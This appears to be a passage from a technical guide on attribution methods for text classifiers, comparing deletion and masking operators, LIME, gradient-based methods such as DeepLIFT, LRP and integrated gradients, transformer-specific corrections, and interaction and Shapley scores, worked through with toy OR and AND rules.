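Zeroing a token can mean setting its embedding to zeros, but *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses "zero" to mean replacing the token with entry 0 in BERT's vocabulary. That entry is the padding token, which has its own embedding.

Deleting characters from the text and then retokenizing it can also change how the remaining characters are split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a 2026 paper on DNA classifiers, describes the same problem with a tokenizer that merges common letter sequences. Replacing 20 to 50 single letters increased the number of tokens by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67, so the output reflected both the lost evidence and the new segmentation. For text, it is safer to tokenize first and then remove entries from the list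 of tokens. Scoring a whole word means removing all its tokens together, because removing only "ish" from "okish" leaves "ok", which is also a word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five operators by removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. They reasoned that a smaller fall means the altered text is less unusual for the classifier. The mask token did well, as did an operator not in the table above, which stops the other tokens from using the removed one through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Unlike dropping, this operator keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, according to the paper's supplement. For BERT on film reviews, zeroing the embedding lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points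 more than the mask token did.

Averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator. This may not be a fair test of averaging, because a language model that fills in half of a review can write fluent text with a different verdict, and the classifier then loses accuracy by classifying the new text correctly.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Harbecke and Alt developed their replacement method because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which can distort the scores. Suppose a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting the last word leaves "It's a .", which it labels negative. Deleting almost any other word would also break the grammar, so many words in a positive sentence get high scores. In a negative sentence, broken grammar only supports the negative label,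 so no word seems to matter.

In their method, OLM, a language model gives each possible replacement w a probability q(w), and the score is

p(x) − Σ q(w) · p(x with w in place of token i)

Deleting "forced" from "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" barely changes the classifier's negative prediction. BERT's replacements for the word include "cold", which keeps the prediction negative, and "warm" and "beautiful", which reverse it almost completely. OLM therefore gives "forced" a high score. The classifier apparently rates "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as strongly positive, which deleting the word would not reveal.

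The average correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores was 0.60 for classifying whether one sentence follows from another and 0.52 for film reviews. It was only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The lower correlation is expected because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which changes the property the classifier predicts.

Kim and colleagues proposed nearly the same method, called input marginalization, but took the difference in log-odds. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they ran the classifier only on replacements with a probability above 0.00001. In one of their examples, a review calls a film "a bit" disappointing. Their method gives "bit" a negative score for the class "negative" because likely alternatives such as "very" would make the criticism stronger.

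Averaging gives highly predictable words scores close to zero, even when the classifier depends on them. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, cite a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793 there, so nearly 98% of the average comes from the original sentence. Even if every other replacement reduced the classifier's probability to zero, the word's score on the probability scale could not exceed 0.021. The score stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers. On their three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, so the problem affects a large share of words.

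A near-zero score for "stepping" is a defensible measure of what the word adds when "stone" is already present. But developers usually want to know whether the classifier uses the word, and the score is a poor guide to that.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Most of these operators produce out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike anything in the training data. Neural networks tend to be less confident about such text, so removing an unimportant token may lower the output just because the resulting text is unusual. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, although the comma provides almost no evidence that the film is good.

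An older form of the objection is that nobody can tell how much of such a drop comes from lost information and how much from the text being unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues find this too weak. They argue that for a particular trained model the cause is unambiguous, since the removal did change the output. They object instead to how people interpret the scores. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the model did not learn from that data how to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, so its response depends on things like its random initialization.

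They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in that training. Suppose the model gives "fine" a 0.7 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.5, "fine" scores 0.2. If a model from another training run also gives "fine" 0.7 but happens to give the mask token 0.9, "fine" scores −0.2.

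Pham and colleagues reply that the problem is small when only one token is missing. Dropping a single token lowered the accuracy of their BERT classifiers by 1.1 to 4.9 points. They found no evidence that input marginalization was better than plain dropping on four tests, including agreement with words that people had highlighted. Kim and colleagues had reported that it was better than existing methods, but they had not compared it with plain dropping. Their deletion test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions, which favoured a method that does the same.

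This is reassuring about classifications but less so about scores. The comma changed the probability by 0.089 without changing the predicted class, so the change would not affect accuracy. A shift of that size hardly matters for a word with a large score, but small scores are much less reliable. Comparing several operators on the same text is a quick way to check them. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, uses more than one operator because each produces its own kind of strange text.

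The more thorough remedy is to train the model on altered text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This made their models up to 22.9 points more accurate on text with missing tokens and nearly eliminated the differences between operators. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 0.7 points on average.

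Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar procedure. They leave half the examples in each training batch intact and mask the rest, each at a random rate between 0% and 100%. Across 16 datasets, they found no loss of performance on unmasked text, though training took up to about twice as long. After ordinary training, their models did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always picks the most common class. In a statistical test of the models' internal values, masked text was consistently in distribution only after training with masking, except on some datasets when the text was fully masked.

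On film reviews, signed leave-one-out scores from these models were much better than gradient scores at finding tokens whose masking hurts performance. On the main measure, where 0 is no better than chance, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and gradients scored 12.2. The test masks tokens, which favors leave-one-out. Madsen and colleagues could not show that the new training improved the scores, because they consider the test invalid for models trained without it.

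I expect this remedy to help most when applied before a developer trains the classifier. Retraining a classifier already in use produces a second model, whose scores may not apply to the original.

### LIME

Leave-one-out measures each word with all the others present, so it can miss an important word when another word is enough to produce the same prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random subsets of the words instead. LIME runs the classifier on each shortened text, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. The linear model uses only a small number of words, and their coefficients are the scores. If the sample contained only the full text and every text with one word missing, a fit without the limit on the number of words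 would return exactly the leave-one-out scores.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME typically needs to run the classifier a thousand or more times per text, and the out-of-distribution objection applies to it more strongly because its samples lack about half their words on average. Pham and colleagues found that removing this many words lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with words suggested by BERT slightly but consistently improved LIME's results in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-scoring words, but it did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights.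 Realistic replacements therefore seem more worthwhile when many words are missing than when only one is. LIME's linear formula may also fit badly if the classifier is strongly nonlinear near the text, so Ribeiro and colleagues recommend checking the fit on the sampled texts.

### Agreement between models

A user who cannot afford hundreds of queries to a commercial model might compute deletion scores on a free one and hope that they also hold for the commercial model. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered true-or-false questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". For each pair of models, they then computed the squared correlation between the two lists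 of changes, which is 1 if one list is an exact linear function of the other and 0 if there is no linear relation.

The median over all pairs was 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words, which were measured on the same 10,000 randomly chosen deletions in every model. The models' answers agreed much better, with a squared correlation of about 0.72 between their log-odds on the intact prompts.

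Measurement noise does not explain the sentence figure, since repeating the measurements gave a ceiling of at least 0.913. Shuffling the sentence scores gave a floor of 0.175. Agreement on single words is about that low, although the floor for words may be different. The 0.72 agreement between the models' answers overstates the contrast with the deletion scores, because much of it comes from agreement on which answer is right. Among questions with the same correct answer, it fell to 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false", close to the agreement on sentence deletions.

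Despite these figures, a deletion score can still be right for the model that produced it. The models may disagree because they rely on different words, or because most words in a long passage barely matter and the changes mainly reflect each model's idiosyncratic response to a slightly broken sentence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the second fits another of its findings. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, against 47% for the other prompts and 29% by chance. Borrowed scores are thus most reliable for large effects, and a user who can afford only a few queries to the commercial model could use them to test the effect of deleting the top-scoring passages.

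## How ReLU and other nonlinear steps distort gradient scores

Gradient times input gives inaccurate scores when the slope changes between the current text and a zero embedding. In a ReLU network, the slope changes abruptly because each unit is either on or off. The two toy classifiers below are small enough to calculate the errors by hand.

### Inactive units

When a text contains both words (a = b = 1), the OR rule 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 1. The input to its ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, where ReLU outputs 0 and has a slope of 0. Gradient and gradient times input are therefore both 0 for each word. If the words are "amazing" and "superb", both score 0, as if neither had contributed to the positive verdict.

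Shrikumar and colleagues point out that an inactive ReLU can still carry information. The ReLU in the OR rule outputs 1 when both words are missing, so an output of 0 means the text contains at least one of them. The derivative doesn't capture this because it measures only the response to a tiny change.

More evidence can lower the scores. If a and b are both 0.4, the OR rule outputs 0.8 and gradient times input correctly gives each word 0.4. If both are 0.6, the output rises to 1 and both scores fall to 0. The output is then saturated, meaning that small changes in the evidence no longer move it. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) call saturation a central issue in understanding nonlinear networks.

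### Thresholds

Shrikumar and colleagues use the unit ReLU(x − 10) to show a different error. At x = 9.9, the output and the gradient-times-input score are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the score is 10.1. The remaining −10 comes from the unit's bias, the constant added to its input. A small increase in x can therefore make an input that scored 0 look decisive, even though the output barely changes.

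Researchers found signs of this distortion in a network trained to detect two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, that they had inserted into artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Gradient times input rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern moderately well, but differed little between moderate and strong matches. As a result, it sometimes gave weak matches far too much importance. On images of handwritten digits, however, gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which corrects for thresholds and saturation. How much these errors matter depends on the network and the data.

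The AND rule, ReLU(a + b − 1), also has a threshold. When both words are present, the slope is 1 for each, so gradient times input gives each word a score of 1. The scores add up to 2 but the output is 1, so they cannot be the words' shares of the output.

### What the biases contribute

A ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. As long as no unit switches, a ReLU network is therefore a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (and its second derivatives are zero). Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this to account for the output exactly:

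output = Σ (gradient × input) + Σ (gradient × bias)

The second sum covers every bias in the network, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For texts that contain both words, the toy rules give:

| Rule | Word a | Word b | Bias inside the ReLU | Bias outside | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | none | 1 |

Under the OR rule, the outer bias gets all the credit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k shows that the gradient-times-input scores then add up exactly to the output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks the full identity by computer and reports that the two sides agree to within 10⁻¹⁵.

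Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reporting scores for the biases as well as the inputs. In image networks, many biases correspond to places in the picture, so their scores can be drawn on it. The drawing is only approximate because, according to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it leaves out biases from the fully connected layers. Bias scores seem less useful for text, since a person whose comment was blocked learns little from hearing that a constant inside the network caused this.

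### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) appears to avoid gradients. It works backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's total. In the AND rule, the ReLU's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so LRP divides the output of 1 into 1 for each word and −1 for the bias.

These scores are the same as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed why in 2016. Each unit's value appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so the values of the intermediate units cancel, leaving the input multiplied by the weights along every active path, which is gradient times input. The result holds if biases count towards each unit's total. If they are left out, the AND rule gives each word 0.5, but the OR rule still gives both words 0 because its inactive unit passes nothing back.

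Ancona and colleagues show that basic LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with its output divided by its input. The two values are equal for a ReLU but can be very different for a sigmoid, where an input of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.25 and a ratio of about 50. The researchers found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid units.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares each unit's value on the actual text with its value on a reference input. Its simpler rule, called Rescale, replaces the slope of a nonlinear step with

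(change in the step's output) / (change in its input)

where both changes are measured from the reference. Take a text with neither word as the reference. In the OR rule, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each word lowers the ReLU's input by 1, and the rule subtracts the ReLU from 1, so each word scores 0.5. In the AND rule, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The ratio is again 0.5, and so is each word's score. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, a reference of 0 gives a score of 0.1, equal to the output.

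Rescale can still miss an input when two inputs push a unit in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. With both references at 0, Rescale assigns a score of 1 to x₂ and 0 to x₁, because x₁'s contribution of −3 through the ReLU cancels its direct contribution of 3.

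Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the upward and downward pushes and averages each one's effect over both possible orders:

- The upward push of 3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.
- The downward push of 1 has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5.

Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output, x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. On the toy rules, RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale because both words push in the same direction.

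Researchers disagree somewhat about whether equal shares are better. Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to give x₂ all the credit, because the output also depends on x₁. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice "somewhat subjective" in almost the same example. For a developer who wants to know which words were necessary for a classification, equal shares seem more useful, since setting either number to 0 would make the output 0. In the DNA experiment, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes missed TAL1 when the task required both patterns, and RevealCancel corrected this. But RevealCancel can also give credit to noise that never pushed a unit past its threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the earlier layers.

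DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass once the reference values are known, but it requires special rules for the network's operations. The version that Ancona and colleagues tested handles multiplication poorly. In their example, the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) outputs 1 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1. With a zero reference, each input scores 1, so the total is twice the output. This version did not give meaningful results on recurrent networks with such multiplications. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products that divides the credit so that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference.

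DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how a network performs a calculation. These two networks from *Axiomatic Attribution* always give the same output:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with references of 0, Rescale gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids this dependence because it uses only ordinary derivatives of the whole network. It moves gradually from the reference r to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. For input number i, the score is

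(xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the straight line from r to x

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding entries. All the token scores add up to the output on the text minus the output on the reference.

For the toy rules, the path starts at a = b = 0 and raises both values together to 1. The OR rule has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and the AND rule has the reverse. The slope averages 0.5 in both cases, so each word scores 0.5. A course notebook by Potts (2022) uses a one-word version of the OR rule, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2. Gradient times input gives 0, while integrated gradients gives 1, the full output.

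Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps. If it uses five equally spaced points ending at the actual text, only two fall in the sloping half of the OR rule's path, and each word scores 0.4. The scores total 0.8 instead of 1 because there are too few steps. *Axiomatic Attribution* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

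Integrated gradients is not always faster than deletion. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 100 steps take about as long as 300 forward passes. Leave-one-out takes about the same time on a 300-token review, and much less on a 20-token one.

Integrated gradients is not the only reasonable way to divide the output. The original paper argued that it is the only method with certain desirable properties, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that do single it out within a particular class of methods, but users still have to decide whether they want those conditions.

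### The choice of reference

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain how the output differs from its value at a reference input, so changing the reference can change every score. Suppose each word occurs in half of the training texts and a developer uses the average text, a = b = 0.5, as the reference. The OR rule outputs 1 there, so there is no difference to explain and both words score 0. The AND rule outputs 0 there, so its words keep their scores of 0.5.

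| Method | OR rule, each word | AND rule, each word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, reference 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, reference 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Srinivas and Fleuret raise the more basic objection that integrated gradients can rank inputs differently at two points where the function has the same slopes. Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero reference, x₁ and x₂ score 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). They prove that scores assigned only to the inputs cannot, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on the formula that applies at the point.

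This is a good reason not to read integrated gradients as a measure of current sensitivity. It matters less to someone who wants to know how the output got from its reference value to its present one, because the earlier part of the path is then relevant.

### Discarding negative signals

Some methods change the backward pass to produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative signals to zero when they reach a ReLU. This does not help with the OR rule, because the signal that reaches its ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation sets that signal to zero, and the ReLU would have blocked it anyway.

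Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious problem with methods of this type. Several versions of LRP pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a series of matrices with no negative entries. Each multiplication mixes the signals much as averaging does, so they become more alike. After enough layers they all point in nearly the same direction, and the later layers can affect little more than the overall scale of the scores.

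The researchers tested this on image networks by sending random signals backwards from the last layer. For almost every modified method, the signals were nearly identical by the time they reached the first layers. One modified version of LRP produced almost the same picture whether it was explaining "Persian cat" or "King Charles Spaniel". DeepLIFT and basic LRP avoided this problem because they keep negative contributions. The experiments did not include text classifiers, but a method that highlights the same words for "positive" and "negative" could not explain why a classifier chose one label over the other.

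### Transformers

BERT and most other current language models are transformers, which are built around attention and mostly use GELU or gated units instead of ReLU.

Saturation also occurs with GELU. If GELU replaces ReLU in the OR rule, the output rises from 0.159 with neither word present to 1.159 with both. But with both present, the slope for each word is −0.083, so gradient times input gives each a small negative score. Integrated gradients with a zero reference still gives each word 0.5.

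With GELU, the input and bias scores also no longer add up exactly to the output. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.841, but its slope times the input is 1.083. Srinivas and Fleuret treat such gaps, here −0.242, as "implicit biases". Gated units multiply two signals, and gradient times input scores each signal as the whole product, so the two scores add up to twice the unit's output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identify two other parts of a transformer that stop the scores from adding up to the output. One is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation. Shrinking every number in the list by 1% has almost no effect on the result, so gradient times input for the whole list adds up to nearly 0. They show that the fraction of the total that remains is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny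 constant that prevents division by zero.

This affects BERT, which adds each word's embedding to a position vector and a segment vector and then normalizes the sum. Computing gradient times input on that sum gives every token a score close to 0, however important the token is. The score for the word embedding alone can be large, but the scores for the position and segment vectors almost exactly cancel it. Integrated gradients has a related problem if its reference sets the whole sum to zero. The output stays nearly constant until the sum is almost zero, so ordinary step sizes miss most of the change.

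The other problem is attention, which computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. The weights also depend on the tokens, so a token can affect the result through both its own vector and the weights. Ali and colleagues show that the token scores no longer add up to the model's output when the vectors and weights are related, which they usually are.

They fix this by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass, then computing gradient times input as usual. This takes a few small code changes and no extra running time. To test it, they started with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restored the original tokens from highest score to lowest. The table shows the average probability of the correct class as tokens are restored, so higher is better.

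| Order of restoring tokens | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant normalization | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse on long reviews. The sum of the corrected scores was also much closer to the model's output, though biases still caused small gaps.

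Ali and colleagues also show a sentence in which their method gives the name "eastwood" less weight than an attention-based method does. They regard this as an improvement, but the model may have relied on the name, so the example shows only that the highlights look more sensible.

The repair holds the attention weights constant, so a word's score leaves out its effect on how much attention other words receive. That effect could be the main reason a word such as "not" matters. A later method, AttnLRP, therefore passes credit through the attention weights as well.

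### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether passing credit through the attention weights brings the scores closer to the effects of deletion. The researchers trained BERT classifiers on short and long film reviews, masked each token in turn, and correlated the resulting changes in the logit with the scores from several methods.

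They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting from the lowest score and once from the highest. With a good method, the output should stay high in the first case and fall quickly in the second. The "removal gap" below is the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, short | Correlation, long | Removal gap, short | Removal gap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
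| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On short reviews, holding the attention weights constant brought the scores much closer to leave-one-out scores. You et al. attribute much of the difference to softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights. AttnLRP approximates softmax with a slope, which can be misleading when removing a token would change the weights a lot. Holding the weights constant in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers.

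They also found that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule splits the credit equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in either order.

A method can correlate poorly with leave-one-out without being wrong. On long reviews, both LRP methods had more than twice leave-one-out's removal gap, probably because long reviews contain many redundant words, and removing just one has little effect. You et al. divided each text's scores by their total, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. This may partly explain the near-zero correlation for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also had a small or negative removal gap, so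 a method whose scores add up correctly may not rank words well.

### Checks before trusting the scores

A user with access to the model can catch several of these problems with a few extra runs. Dropout must be off during every run. In Potts's notebook, the prediction function turns dropout back on when it finishes, so the code scores every sentence after the first with dropout active.

**Scale the input.** Multiply all the embeddings by 1.01 and then by 0.99, and run the classifier on both versions. For a smooth network, and for a ReLU network in which no unit switches between the two runs,

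(f(1.01x) − f(0.99x)) / 0.02 ≈ Σ (gradient × input)

If the two sides differ a lot, the code probably has an error, such as using the wrong embeddings. If they agree with each other but are far from the output, the scores are not shares of the output. For example, the left side is 2 for the AND rule and 0 for the OR rule, although both rules output 1.

Integrated gradients should add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the reference. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps. Once the total is right, recomputing the scores with a second sensible reference shows whether the ranking depends on that choice. If it does, the explanation should state which reference it uses.

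One way to test a saliency method on a two-class model is to compute scores for both classes. Signed scores for the difference between the logits should change sign when the classes are swapped. If a method highlights the same words with the same signs for both classes, its scores do not explain the decision.

Gradient scores can be checked by removing the highest-scoring words one at a time and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Ancona and colleagues extend this check to groups by removing random sets of inputs and correlating the change in output with the sum of the scores. In their tests, removing single inputs was best at identifying the few most important ones, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at predicting the effect of removing many inputs together. Groups are worth testing even when the single-word results agree. Under the OR rule, for example, gradient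 times input and leave-one-out both give each word a score of 0, but removing both words changes the output from 1 to 0.

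## Joint effects that single-word scores miss

When a text contains both words, leave-one-out scores each word 0 under the OR rule, because either word alone keeps the output at 1. Under the AND rule, which needs both words, removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. The AND scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1, because leave-one-out counts the words' shared effect twice. Running the classifier once more with both words removed reveals the problem in both cases, because the output falls by 1, which matches neither the OR total of 0 nor the AND total of 2.

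### The interaction between two words

Let f be the classifier's output on four versions of a text: with both words, with only a, with only b and with neither. The interaction between the words is

f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

This is how much more b adds to the output when a is present than when a is absent. It is 0 if the words simply add their effects. The OR rule gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 because each word makes the other unnecessary, and such words are called redundant. The AND rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 because neither word does anything alone, and such words are called synergic.

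The sign of an interaction should be read alongside the direction in which the words move the output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives examples from a BERT classifier that estimates the probability that a film review is positive. "Never" and "forgot" each lower this probability, but in "I have Never forgot this movie" they have an interaction of +0.818. "Blown away" scores +0.283, since the two words are praise only when they occur together. "Headache" and "instead" also interact positively (+0.396), in a review by someone who hoped for an entertaining history of Texas. Both words lower the probability, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the positive interaction here means that they are partly redundant.

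A negative interaction can also mean that one word cancels the other. Suppose "good" alone gives an output of 1, while "not" alone and "not good" both give 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, exactly as under the OR rule, but nobody would call "not" a substitute for "good". Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, propose a separate redundancy score for such cases. It compares the gain from adding both features with the larger of the two single gains:

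redundancy score = (smaller of the two, or 0 if negative) / (1 + difference between the two)

They average the numerator and denominator of this fraction over many contexts. In a single context, the OR words score 1 and "not good" scores 0. But the formula leaves out the smaller of the two single-word gains, so a decisive word paired with an irrelevant one also scores 1. The interaction for that pair is 0, so it seems safest to call two words redundant only if the redundancy score is high and the interaction is negative.

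### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose a text has a logit of 0 without two particular words, and each word adds 3 regardless of the other. The interaction is 0 in log-odds but not in probability:

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.41 |

On the probability scale the words look redundant, because the first one raises the probability most of the way to 1. If the rest of the text puts the logit at −6 instead, the same words raise the probability from 0.002 to 0.047 and then to 0.5. Their interaction is now +0.41, so they look synergistic, although the classifier combines them in the same way.

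Interactions can be measured in log-odds, which are better for learning how the model combines evidence, or in probabilities, which are better for predicting how the score a user sees will change. An explanation that reports an interaction should name the scale, because even the interaction's sign can depend on it.

### Möbius terms

With more than two words, there can be interactions among three or more at once. Möbius terms separate all of these effects. The term for the empty set is the output on an empty text. The term for a single word is the change when that word joins the empty text. The term for a pair is the interaction defined above, measured with every other word missing. In general, the term for a set of words T is

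m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) f(U)

where U runs over all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set, and |T| is the number of words in T. The terms for T and all its subsets add up to the output on T. According to *shapiq* (2024), a software package for computing interactions, no other measure has this property for every subset.

The output on the full text is therefore the sum of all the terms. Removing word i eliminates exactly the terms that contain i, which means that

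leave-one-out score of i = sum of m(T) over every T that contains i

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this identity for a word added to any set of other words. Under the OR rule, each word has a term of 1 and the pair has a term of −1, so each leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. Under the AND rule, the single-word terms are 0 and the pair's term is 1, so each score is 0 + 1 = 1. A term for k words counts toward k scores, so leave-one-out scores need not add up to the output.

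Möbius terms for larger sets are hard to interpret. For example, in an OR rule where any one of "amazing", "superb" and "wonderful" is enough, the single terms are 1, the pair terms are −1 and the term for all three is +1. The last term is positive even though the words are purely redundant, because it only corrects the pair terms, which together subtract too much.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as the average effect of adding an input, taken over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Under the OR rule, the first word added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while under the AND rule the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each word comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 under both rules.

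| Score | OR rule, each word | AND rule, each word |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (word arrives last) | 0 | 1 |
| First entry (word joins an empty text) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | 1 |

The Shapley value divides each term of the Möbius expansion equally among the words in that term, whereas leave-one-out assigns the whole term to every one of them. Dividing the terms removes the double counting, so the Shapley values always add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the empty text.

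The Shapley value cannot distinguish the OR rule from the AND rule. Tsai and colleagues list four properties that together single out the Shapley value, and two of them force this result: the scores must add up to the total, and words that play the same role must score the same. The total is 1 and the two words are interchangeable under both rules, so any method with these two properties gives each word 0.5. Integrated gradients with a zero reference also gives 0.5. A moderator who sees two words with equal scores therefore cannot tell whether removing one of them would let a blocked comment through.

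### The Shapley interaction index

The interaction between two words can change with the words around them. In the three-word OR rule, "amazing" and "superb" have an interaction of −1 if "wonderful" is missing. If "wonderful" is present, the output is 1 in all four versions of the text and the interaction is 0. Testing pairs only in the full text would miss this redundancy, just as leave-one-out misses it for two words.

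The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over contexts. For words a and b in a text of n words,

index(a, b) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × (interaction of a and b when S is present)

where S runs over every set of the other words. The weights amount to a simple procedure: average the interaction over all contexts of the same size, then average the results over all the sizes. The three-word OR rule gives (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for each pair. With only two words in the text there is a single context, so the index is −1 for the OR rule and 1 for the AND rule.

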